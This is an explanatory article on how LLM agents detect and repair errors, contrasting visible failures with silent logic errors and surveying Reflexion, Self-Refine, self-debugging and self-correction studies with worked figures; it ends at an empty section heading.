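# How LLM agents correct errors after a visible failure, and why silent logical errors escape them

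## Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running code or opening a file. Software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text, and the model picks the next action, until it stops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding software that assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls, tracks state and schedules checks and retries.

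Agents fix many of their mistakes without help, but which ones they fix depends heavily on whether anything reports the mistake. An *explicit signal*, such as a crash, a failed test or a grader's verdict, gives the agent a reason to revisit its work. A *silent* error, or covert error, is a wrong step, state or result that triggers none of the checks in use. Neither word implies that the agent is hiding anything.

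An invented example shows the difference. A shop owner gives an agent a spreadsheet of orders and asks for total March sales, leaving out refunds. The columns are `Date`, `Type` and `Amount`. Each row is a sale or a refund, and refunds appear as positive amounts. The March sales come to €48,200 and the March refunds to €3,100, so the right answer is €48,200.

In version A, the agent's code refers to a column named `Sales` that doesn't exist, so the program stops with an exception. In version B, the agent uses the right column but adds up all the March rows, including refunds. It reports €51,300, which is about 6% too high but looks like an ordinary number.

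### The correction loop

Correcting a mistake takes six steps: act, observe the result, detect that something is wrong, diagnose it, repair it, and recheck. Engineers worked in roughly this order long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides the removal of faults during development into verification, diagnosis and correction, followed by a second verification to check that the fix broke nothing else. Diagnosis and correction start only if the first verification finds a problem.

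In Version A, the agent goes through all six steps. It runs its code (act), and the harness returns an error message with the name of the missing column (observe). Detecting the error takes no extra work, because the error message is the next thing the model reads (detect). The agent then lists the existing columns (diagnose), replaces `Sales` with `Amount` (repair) and runs the code again, which now returns a number (recheck).

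Version B stops after the second step. The agent runs its code, gets 51,300 back and writes its reply. One extra condition on the `Type` column would have fixed the error, and any model able to write the original code could have added it. The agent never tries, because *reactive* correction needs a signal to start from and this run produces none. Only *proactive* correction, in which an agent re-examines a step although nothing has visibly failed, could have caught the error.

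The recheck in version A shows only that the code now runs. If the agent fixes the column name but forgets to filter out the refunds, the code will run and still include them, as in version B.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a trace $\tau_{\le t}$, which is the record so far of its reasoning, actions and observations. It draws its next action from a policy, $a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$. An error detector is a function $D(g, \tau_{\le t})$ that outputs 1 to flag an error and 0 otherwise. The detector isn't given the correct answer, so it has to identify errors from the goal and the trace alone.

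Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and injected a single fault into the tools in most runs. Some faults came with an explicit error: the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter. In other runs, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value.

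The second figure overstates how well agents catch wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which Kraishan had injected nothing (sometimes with good reason, since the simulated tools produce real login and balance errors). Explicit errors raised the reporting rate 64.5 points above that baseline, and wrong values raised it 32 points. A line in the prompt telling the agent to check each result made no difference. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the best of late 2026, so the absolute rates may since have improved. But the 6% overstatement in version B is subtler than any of the shifted numbers in the experiment.

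An agent nearly always has to detect an error before it can diagnose or repair it, but detection doesn't guarantee either. *SilentProbe* (2026) covers agents that query live web services, some of which return zero rows and no error when a query uses a term outside the service's own vocabulary. The agent retried with a different value in 11 of the 94 runs that ended on an empty response, and none of the 11 got any data. The models had noticed that something was wrong but could not find out what, so they tried synonyms ("security", then "cybersecurity") for a word they had no way of guessing. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for agents that operate a computer across several applications. Hints that an error had occurred helped less with diagnosis than hints that also located it, and even when agents had the location, undoing the damage remained hard.

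Agents also sometimes recover from an error without any sign of having recognised it. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of web and desktop agents and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them. The annotators could identify a step at which the agent recognised its mistake in 553 of those recoveries, but not in the other 172. In their example, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs, then picks the right product without ever diagnosing the detour. Errors of this sort are resolved because the agent's later steps make them irrelevant. That cannot happen in Version B, where the wrong total is the last thing the agent produces.

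### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field that studies how far people can justifiably rely on a computer system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which are synonyms in everyday speech. Avižienis and colleagues define a *failure* as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the established or supposed cause of an error. Wang and colleagues apply these definitions to LLM agents almost unchanged.

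In version B, the fault is the missing filter in the code or, one level further back, the agent's reading of "sales" as "every row". The error is the figure 51,300 in memory. The failure happens when the agent sends that figure to the shop owner. Correction has to happen between the error and the failure. Many errors never cause a failure. If the agent had computed the total but not used it, for example, there would have been no failure.

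Avižienis and colleagues count an error as *detected* once a message or signal indicates its presence, and as *latent* until then. Failures are likewise *signaled* or *unsignaled*. So version A contains a detected error and, if the repair goes well, no failure at all, while version B contains a latent error that turns into an unsignaled failure. (A warning for anyone who reads the older literature: "silent failure" there means that a system delivers nothing whatsoever. Writers on LLM agents use it for a system that delivers something wrong with no warning attached.)

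Agents make latent errors harder to find in one respect. Conventional software can check that a stored item has not been corrupted since it was saved. Wang and colleagues point out that much of an agent's state is semantic, so an uncorrupted item can still be wrong. The 51,300, for example, is wrong but would pass any integrity check.

### Exceptions, tests and the oracle problem

A running program raises an exception when it cannot continue as written, for example because it divides by zero, tries to open a missing file, or asks for a column that isn't there. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues classify crash detection as an *implicit* check, which needs no knowledge of the domain and applies to nearly all programs.

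A unit test also needs an expected value. *Oracle Testing* (2020), an essay in the newsletter Computer Things, analyzes the simplest kind of test, `assert mult(2,3) == 6`, which runs the function on one example and compares the output with the expected value. The comparison is the harder part because somebody has to supply the 6.

For the spreadsheet, a unit test might use a tiny table with sales of €100 and €50 and a refund of €30, and check that the total is €150. The code from version B returns €180, so the test fails and signals the error to the agent. But if the agent writes the test itself with the same misreading of "sales", the test will check for €180 and pass. A self-test that passes although the work is wrong is a *false green*.

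Version B is a *logic error*, meaning the program is valid and runs to the end but does the wrong thing. A textbook example is a function that averages two numbers as `a + b / 2`. Division comes before addition, so the function returns 7 for 4 and 6 instead of 5. The language accepts this expression because a programmer could legitimately want to add one number to half of another.

Catching a logic error requires what software testers call a *test oracle*, which Barr and colleagues define as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The difficulty of getting one is called the *oracle problem*. They compare real oracles with a perfect one, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer but which nobody has outside trivial cases. A real oracle is unsound if it accepts wrong behaviour and incomplete if it rejects correct behaviour. In general, no test oracle avoids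 both faults. "The code ran without an exception" is a very unsound oracle, since it accepts version B.

The shop's audited accounts would be a good oracle for the March total, but an owner who already had that figure would have had little reason to ask the agent for it. Most work that people want to delegate likewise has no known answer to check against.

The request can also be at fault. If the owner had asked only for "March sales" without mentioning refunds, comparing the output with the request would not show whether the output was right. Avižienis and colleagues include such cases among specification faults and note that people may recognise the resulting failure only afterwards, through its consequences. For the shop, one consequence might be a tax return that doesn't add up.

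### Silent to which checks?

Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the checks as much as on the error. Version A produces an error message because the software looks up column names and rejects unknown ones. A more lenient tool might treat a missing column as zeros, and the same mistake would then produce a total of €0 with no message. Adding the three-row test with the right expected value would expose the error in Version B. Even a crash is an error signal only by convention. Barr and colleagues observe that implicit oracles "are not universal", and that crashing can be desired behaviour in a system whose purpose is to find crashes.

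Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, tried to turn silent errors into visible failures. They first examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of these runs (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. The team then built RADAR, a runtime that compares each operation with what it has recorded about the data. In the cases it supports, RADAR rejects a column name that appears in none of the known inputs. It rejects the filter `country = 'United States'` if a complete list of the column's values contains only USA and Canada. It also stops a query that combines two five-row rankings with no rule for pairing the rows, which would otherwise run without an error and produce a well-formed table of 25 meaningless rows.

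Across 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Among the substantive answers, errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, dropped from 12.4% to 3.7%, but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and remained the most frequent kind.

Version B is an error of scope. A runtime like this can check that "refund" is a real value in the `Type` column, but it has no grounds for rejecting a query that includes refund rows, because only the owner's request gives the reason to exclude them. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar errors in business reporting. In one, the query omits a required exclusion filter. In another, the agent writes in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. Comparing the rationale with the query would expose this second error, if someone has set up that check.

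### The arithmetic of one round of correction

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes exactly what a single round of correction can achieve. The system extracts claims from a model's answer, such as the formula of a compound, and checks them against databases. When a check fails, the model is shown the database value and regenerates the claim.

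Take a large batch of results, of which a fraction $e_0$ are wrong. Four rates describe the round:

- $r_d$, the detection rate, is the share of wrong results that the check flags.
- $r_p$, the repair rate, is the share of those flagged errors that end up right.
- $\varphi$, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct results that the check flags anyway.
- $\rho$ is the share of false alarms in which the attempted correction spoils a correct result.

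Results without a flag stay as they are. After the round, a result can be wrong in two ways. Either it was wrong to begin with and did not get both a flag and a successful repair, which accounts for $e_0(1 - r_d r_p)$ of the batch. Or it was right, drew a false alarm and came out spoiled, which accounts for $(1 - e_0)\varphi\rho$. No result can be in both groups, so the new error rate is the sum:

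$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\varphi\rho$$

For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured an initial error rate of $e_0 = 0.22$, a detection rate of $r_d = 0.82$ and a repair rate of $r_p = 0.97$, and treated the false-alarm term as negligible. The product $r_d r_p$ is about 0.795, so roughly 20.5% of the errors should survive, giving a final error rate of $0.22 \times 0.205$, or about 4.5%. The observed rate was about 4%. A close match is expected, because the identity is bookkeeping and its rates come from the same experiment, but the identity does show where an improvement comes from. Across three kinds of claim, the repair rate stayed between 0.80 and 0.97 while the detection rate ranged from 0.19 to 0.94, so differences in detection accounted for nearly all the variation in benefit.

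Because the two rates multiply, a high repair rate cannot compensate for missing detection. Set $r_d = 0$ and the identity becomes

$$e_1 = e_0 + (1 - e_0)\varphi\rho \;\ge\; e_0$$

When no errors are detected, the repair rate doesn't matter. At best the results stay the same, and any false alarm that spoils a correct result makes them worse. Polat and colleagues found such a case. The model Qwen3-235B got 59% of formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) wrong, counting only the cases where it gave a value. The verifier caught none of 57 such errors during generation, and the correction loop brought no significant gain.

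In a hypothetical run over 100 shops, the sales agent gets 20 totals wrong, each time by counting refunds. The harness flags any March total more than 30% above February's. Refunds add only a few percent, so the rule flags none of the 20. It does flag 8 of the 80 correct totals ($\varphi = 0.1$), from shops whose sales really rose that much. In 4 of those 8 ($\rho = 0.5$), the agent makes the total wrong by discarding genuine orders as duplicates. The number of wrong totals therefore rises from 20 to 24, or $e_1 = 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.24$.

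Real checks misfire this way too. Polat and colleagues found that a naive check of band gaps, an electronic property of materials, flagged 116 answers, of which 107 were correct. The check flagged these correct answers because the models had given experimental values and the database held calculated ones. Correction can do the most harm to agents that are usually right. On physical constants, two models started with every answer correct, so $e_0$ was zero and only the harm term remained. Their accuracy fell to 97% and 94% after correction, though with so few questions neither drop was statistically significant.

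Raising $r_d$ may not improve accuracy, because the identity treats the four rates as given, while in practice they move together. Polat and colleagues added a second detector for formation energies, which flagged an answer when the model gave different values on repeated attempts. Detection rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The new detector also flagged many correct answers and supplied no reference value, so only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after regeneration. The exception in version A both stopped the run and named the missing column. A warning that the March total "looks unreliable" would only stop the run, and repeating the round, as methods such as Self-Refine do, would not by itself identify the cause.

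## Reflexion: retrying after a failed test

Knowing that an attempt failed helps an agent only if it can work out why. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short note about what went wrong after each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The model's weights don't change, so everything the agent learns is in the notes.

Retrying on feedback is still the usual design. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of coding agents and finds that six of the nine driven by an LLM, including OpenHands and Codex CLI, respond to a failed test by adjusting the failed attempt rather than discarding it and generating a new one.

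### The loop

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator, a self-reflection model and a memory. One trial goes as follows:

1. The actor, an LLM, attempts the task. This produces a trajectory $\tau_t$, the record of its actions and their results.
2. The evaluator $M_e$ scores the trajectory, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$. The score is often just pass or fail.
3. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model (another LLM prompt) reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier notes, and writes a new note $sr_t$.
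4. The harness adds the note to memory, which holds only the last one to three notes, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator scores an attempt as correct or the trials run out. The evaluator is therefore the only part that detects errors, and the other parts run only after it reports a failure.

The evaluator depends on the task. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues graded each attempt against the answer key. For household tasks they used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which the agent types commands such as `take mug 1 from desk 1` and reads what happens. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so the team wrote a heuristic that counts an attempt as failed if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than 3 cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. The harness then resets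 the room for the next trial.

With this heuristic, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. A comparison agent that got the same resets but wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. Many of its failures began when it acted as if it held an object that it had never picked up. Nothing flagged this silent error at the time, but the task stayed incomplete, and the agent eventually hit the limit of 30 actions, which was an explicit signal of failure.

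A note can help even if it is partly wrong. In one published run, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1, takes the mug, walks to desk 2 and tries to use the lamp there, and the simulator returns "Nothing happens." In its note, the agent attributes the failure to the order of the steps and recommends finding the lamp first. It also records that the lamp is on desk 1. In the second trial, the agent again takes the mug first, but it stays at desk 1, and the lamp works.

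Sometimes the notes don't help. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its notes contained nothing useful.

### Self-written tests and the stopping rule

For programming tasks, the evaluator is a set of tests that the model writes from the problem description. The harness throws out any that aren't valid code and keeps at most six. A program that passes them all goes to the benchmark's hidden tests for grading.

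On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar collection of basic problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. To find out why, Shinn and colleagues compared the verdicts of the self-written tests with the true correctness of the programs:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed | Correct, among programs that failed |
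|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

The fourth column counts false greens, such as the sales agent's €180 test. After a false green, the evaluator reports success, so the loop ends and the harness submits the program. The self-reflection model never runs and the remaining trials go unused, so a higher trial limit or better notes would make no difference.

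When a correct program fails a bad test, the retry loop at least continues. Shinn and colleagues prefer this kind of mistake because the agent may still notice that the test is wrong and leave the code unchanged.

The 16.3% is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is different from the share of wrong programs that pass. The second share, and with it the detection rate $r_d$, takes a short calculation. Let $p$ be the fraction of MBPP Python programs that pass their own tests. If the table describes GPT-4's first programs, of which 80.1% were correct, then

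$$0.837p + 0.59(1-p) = 0.801$$

and $p$ is about 0.85. Wrong programs that pass make up $0.85 \times 0.163$, or about 14% of the total, while all wrong programs make up 20%. So the tests catch only about 30% of the wrong programs. The same calculation for HumanEval gives about 95%. If the table describes the final programs instead, the detection rates are roughly 48% and 86%. Either way, GPT-4's tests were much better at exposing its mistakes on HumanEval.

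False greens can't fully explain the 3-point drop on MBPP Python, though Shinn and colleagues attribute it to them. A false green leaves a wrong program unchanged, which prevents an improvement but doesn't lower the score. MBPP Rust had about the same rate of false greens and still gained 4.5 points. The drop in Python more likely came from correct programs that the agent broke after they failed a bad test, or from chance differences between two sets of GPT-4 outputs.

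The agent did worse without tests than with imperfect ones. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. An agent that wrote notes but had no tests solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when to stop and kept editing correct programs. An agent with tests but no notes solved 60%, and Reflexion, which uses both, solved 68%. Each 8-point gap is four problems.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Reflexion also runs the hidden tests on the code before repairing it. That would protect correct programs from bad tests, and would make chance the more likely cause of the MBPP drop. An agent outside a benchmark wouldn't have hidden tests to run. In the paper's own experiments without this check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 94.5% on HumanEval. After two rounds of repair with details of each failed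 test, it scored 97.6% when the tests came from the benchmark and 87.2% when the model had written them.

The four models in the study got 77% to 90% of the individual expected outputs right. But each suite had ten tests, and only 44% to 59% of the suites were entirely correct, so many correct programs failed at least one wrong test. Self-written tests worked better on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.3% after one round in which it learned only whether its program had passed. More of the failing programs were actually wrong, so the model tried to repair working code less often.

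### Is repair worth its cost?

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin et al., 2023) studies a similar loop called Self-Debugging. In each turn, the model writes a program, explains it in plain language and receives feedback on whether the program is correct. The feedback comes from unit tests if the task has any, and otherwise from the model. The loop ends when the feedback is positive or after ten turns.

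Feedback helped much more when it included test results. When GPT-4 translated functions from C++ to Python and saw the results of ten tests for each function, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.4%. Without running the tests, its best accuracy was 78.4%. GPT-3.5 rose from 89.1% to 92.7% with test results and stayed at 89.1% without them. Chen and colleagues describe both models as overconfident in their first programs.

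Explanation alone sometimes exposes a silent error. For database queries, which came with no tests, the older model Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1%. In one example, the question is which countries have both English and French as official languages, but the first query returns countries where people speak both, whether or not they are official. The model explains the query in words, compares the explanation with the question and adds the missing condition. This mistake is nearly the same as the missing refund filter in version B. Faulty filter conditions accounted for about a quarter of the errors Codex fixed. For GPT-4, however, the whole procedure added only 0.4 points.

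Each repair also uses model calls that could have gone to a fresh attempt. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two strategies at equal budgets. Both used the full set of tests, so neither could mistake a wrong program for a right one. On 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of coding challenges, GPT-4 did best with many initial programs and few repairs of each. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. A varied first batch is more likely to contain a nearly correct program, and repeated repairs seldom make up for not having one.

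Once a test had shown that a program was wrong, the main obstacle to repairing it was explaining the bug. Olausson and colleagues had GPT-4 repair 40 of its own failing programs using either its own explanations of the bugs or those of human programmers. The repaired programs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones. The human programmers said they were unsure in 7 cases, while GPT-4 never did.

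*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) suggests that the effect of showing a model its failed program depends on the model. It tests small coding models with up to eight attempts per problem. In a placebo condition, the model sees its failed program with uninformative feedback. Compared with starting afresh, the placebo lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.9 points for one with 3 billion. Real feedback had no statistically significant advantage over the placebo. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts and the best repair method performed about equally, but repair used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

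More capable models gain more from repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four rounds of repair with error messages from the benchmark's own tests. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. Those gains are relative to a single attempt, and some of them would also have come from trying again without the error messages. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs and returns the wrong output. Logic errors therefore remain harder to repair even after a test exposes them. A failed assertion shows only that the result is wrong, whereas an undefined-name error identifies the name.

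### Loops that break working programs

When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, they saw the danger of an agent editing correct code, which *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) has since studied. In that study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to revise faulty HumanEval programs three times, with no option to stop early. It received an up-to-date test report before each revision. The share of programs that were correct was 82.0% after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. The share of runs that had produced a correct program at some point rose from 82.0% after the first revision to 85.3% after the third, so 16% of the runs had found a correct program and lost it by the end.

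Let $q_t$ be the share of programs that are correct after revision $t$, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a correct one. Then

$$q_{t+1} - q_t = (1-q_t)\alpha - q_t\beta$$

This is the one-round identity from Polat and colleagues in another form, with $\alpha = r_d r_p$ and $\beta = \varphi\rho$. Another revision breaks more programs than it fixes once $q_t$ exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For example, if a revision fixes 45% of wrong programs and breaks 5% of correct ones, the threshold is 90%.

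Ending the run once the tests pass means that the agent keeps a wrong program that passes them, but it also prevents the agent from breaking a correct one. Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 runs under different stopping rules. When the model alone decided that it was finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong, compared with 2.4% when the program also had to pass the visible tests.

Even a real error report can mislead an agent if it describes an earlier version of the program. Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model correct programs together with failure reports from earlier, faulty versions. The model broke the program in 34 of 135 runs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. It broke the program 17 times when given neutral filler text of the same length, so a long prompt may account for part of the harm. In one task given to a 7-billion-parameter model,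 a cipher was supposed to shift letters by 4 places, but an earlier version had shifted them by 12. When shown the old report, the model changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

The team then tried a guard that accepts a revision only if it passes an extra set of tests, and otherwise keeps the last version that passed. Revisions broke working programs 13 times in 135 runs without the guard and never with it, but successful repairs of faulty programs also fell, from 100 to 93. The guard missed the target the team had set in advance for correctly completed tasks. Gao and colleagues tested small models on short problems, and they don't claim that the strongest models break working code at the same rates.

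### Getting more out of a bare failure

Programming tools often show what kind of mistake occurred, but many other tasks return only "failed". *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes DARC, a system meant to supply the missing detail in advance. DARC runs an agent on practice tasks, then an LLM reads summaries of the failures and picks the most common type. DARC discards every remedy that doesn't suit that type, scores the rest on training tasks, and settles on a short sequence of remedies before the final evaluation.

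On ALFWorld, the typical failure was a command that the room's current state didn't allow. DARC ranks the allowed commands, shows the agent only the top 12 and adds instructions for recovering. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on 134 unfamiliar tasks rose from 39.55% to 90.30%. Both the ranked list and the instructions were necessary. In a separate comparison, the agent solved 53 tasks with neither, 52 with only the instructions, 58 with only the list and 119 with both.

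The diagnosis was different in AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps. There, the agent didn't know the right procedures. In a test of extracting financial data, it often found the right answer but gave it in the wrong format. Fixing the format raised average accuracy on the financial tasks from 38.00% to 94.50%, while a remedy meant for another type of failure left it at 37.75%. But on AppWorld's harder tasks, agents given a general playbook of advice completed more tasks than agents using DARC, with both of the Qwen models tested.

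DARC still depends on the benchmark's verifier to detect failures. The verifier provides its training scores, and when DARC has several remedies to try, it moves on to the next only after the verifier rejects the last attempt. The shop owner has no verifier for the March total, so the agent in version B would never try a second remedy.

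## Self-Refine and self-correction without an answer key

When a task comes with no tests and no verifier, the easiest critic to use is the model that did the work. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which one model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. Researchers have argued since 2023 over how much self-criticism helps.

### One model as writer, critic and editor

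Self-Refine uses a model $\mathcal{M}$ with three prompts. The first produces a draft $y_0$ from the input $x$. The second asks for feedback on the current version, and the third asks for a rewrite:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The sign $\|$ joins pieces of text, so the prompt for each rewrite contains all the earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop, or after four rounds. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The feedback describes this as slow and suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which the rewrite uses.

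Reflexion's evaluator could draw on an answer key or run tests. Self-Refine instead prompts the model to evaluate its own output, so any error the model fails to notice stays silent.

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The gains were large on tasks that depend on style or on meeting listed requirements. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 listed concepts, its coverage score rose from 15.0% to 45.0%. In a blind comparison of 150 dialogue replies, the researchers preferred the refined reply 47.6% of the time and the first draft 19.7% of the time, with no preference in the rest.

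Self-Refine barely changed accuracy on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to poor error detection. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about 25% of the solutions were wrong. Even if every objection was justified, ChatGPT detected at most about 24% of the wrong solutions ($r_d \le 0.06/0.252 \approx 0.24$). A model can find a missing word by comparing its sentence with the list, but a wrong step in a solution often looks as plausible as a right one.

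Detecting errors was only part of the problem. When the team told the models which answers were wrong, GPT-3.5's score rose only to 68.9%, which means it repaired about 13% of its errors. GPT-4's score rose to 93.8%. The team also read 35 failed refinements of programs and mathematical solutions. They attributed 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, 33% to feedback that misidentified where the error was, and only 6% to rewrites that misapplied good feedback.

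### What the answer key was doing

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. Several earlier successes, including Reflexion's on question answering, had relied on an answer key.

In the experiment, the model answers a question, receives an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers again based on that review. It does at most two rounds of this. In one successful run, GPT-3.5 calculates how much a party host will spend on gift bags at 2 dollars each. She has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The model first subtracts the absent quarter twice and gets 18 dollars. After the review, it corrects the mistake and gives the right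 answer, 24 dollars.

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure both with and without the key. With the key, the harness compares each answer with the correct one and stops as soon as they match. Without it, the model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 took the full question sets, and GPT-4 took random samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA). All figures are percentages of correct answers:

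| Model and benchmark | First answer | With the key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

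Every score rose, but only with the answer key. In the one-round identity, the key gives $r_d = 1$ and $\varphi = 0$, because it flags every wrong answer and no correct ones. The harness never asks the model to reconsider a correct answer, so the score can't fall, however often the model would change a correct answer to a wrong one if asked.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out how many answers must have changed in the GPT-4 runs on GSM8K. The model started with 191 of 200 right and finished with 195 when it had the answer key. Because the key protected correct answers from being changed, the model must have fixed exactly four wrong ones. Without the key, it had 183 right after one round, a net loss of eight. It could have fixed at most nine wrong answers, so it must have changed between eight and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

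An answer key also helps the model by narrowing its choices. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so each "wrong" verdict eliminates one. A program that picked at random among the remaining options would fix a quarter of the wrong answers on the first retry and half within two. Two random retries alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that Huang and colleagues measured.

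GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA it changed its answers far more often, probably because several options usually sound relevant and the instruction to find problems pushes it towards a different one. Similarly, a sales agent that had correctly reported €48,200 might decide, when told to look for problems, that it should have subtracted the refunds.

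### A better first prompt, and a plain vote

Some apparent self-correction happens because the first prompt didn't state the task clearly. Huang and colleagues noticed that in the task with listed concepts, the original Self-Refine prompt didn't clearly ask the model to use *all* of them. Only the feedback prompt made this requirement clear. Madaan and colleagues had reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0% to 67.0%, and Huang and colleagues measured a rise from 53.0% to 61.1% with a later version of the model. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% with one model call. Self-correction took seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1%.

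The second control concerns *debate*, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers before answering again. Huang and colleagues compared it with *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the harness takes the most common result. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer. Three copies that debated for two rounds produced nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. With six responses each, the vote scored 85.3% and debate scored 83.2%. The benefit of debate in this experiment therefore seems to come from having several answers to choose from rather than from the criticism.

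Showing a model another model's solutions can greatly improve its accuracy or reduce it. When Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral received Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The weaker model's solutions misled the stronger one, which had no way to identify the solutions it should ignore.

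### Accuracy over repeated rounds

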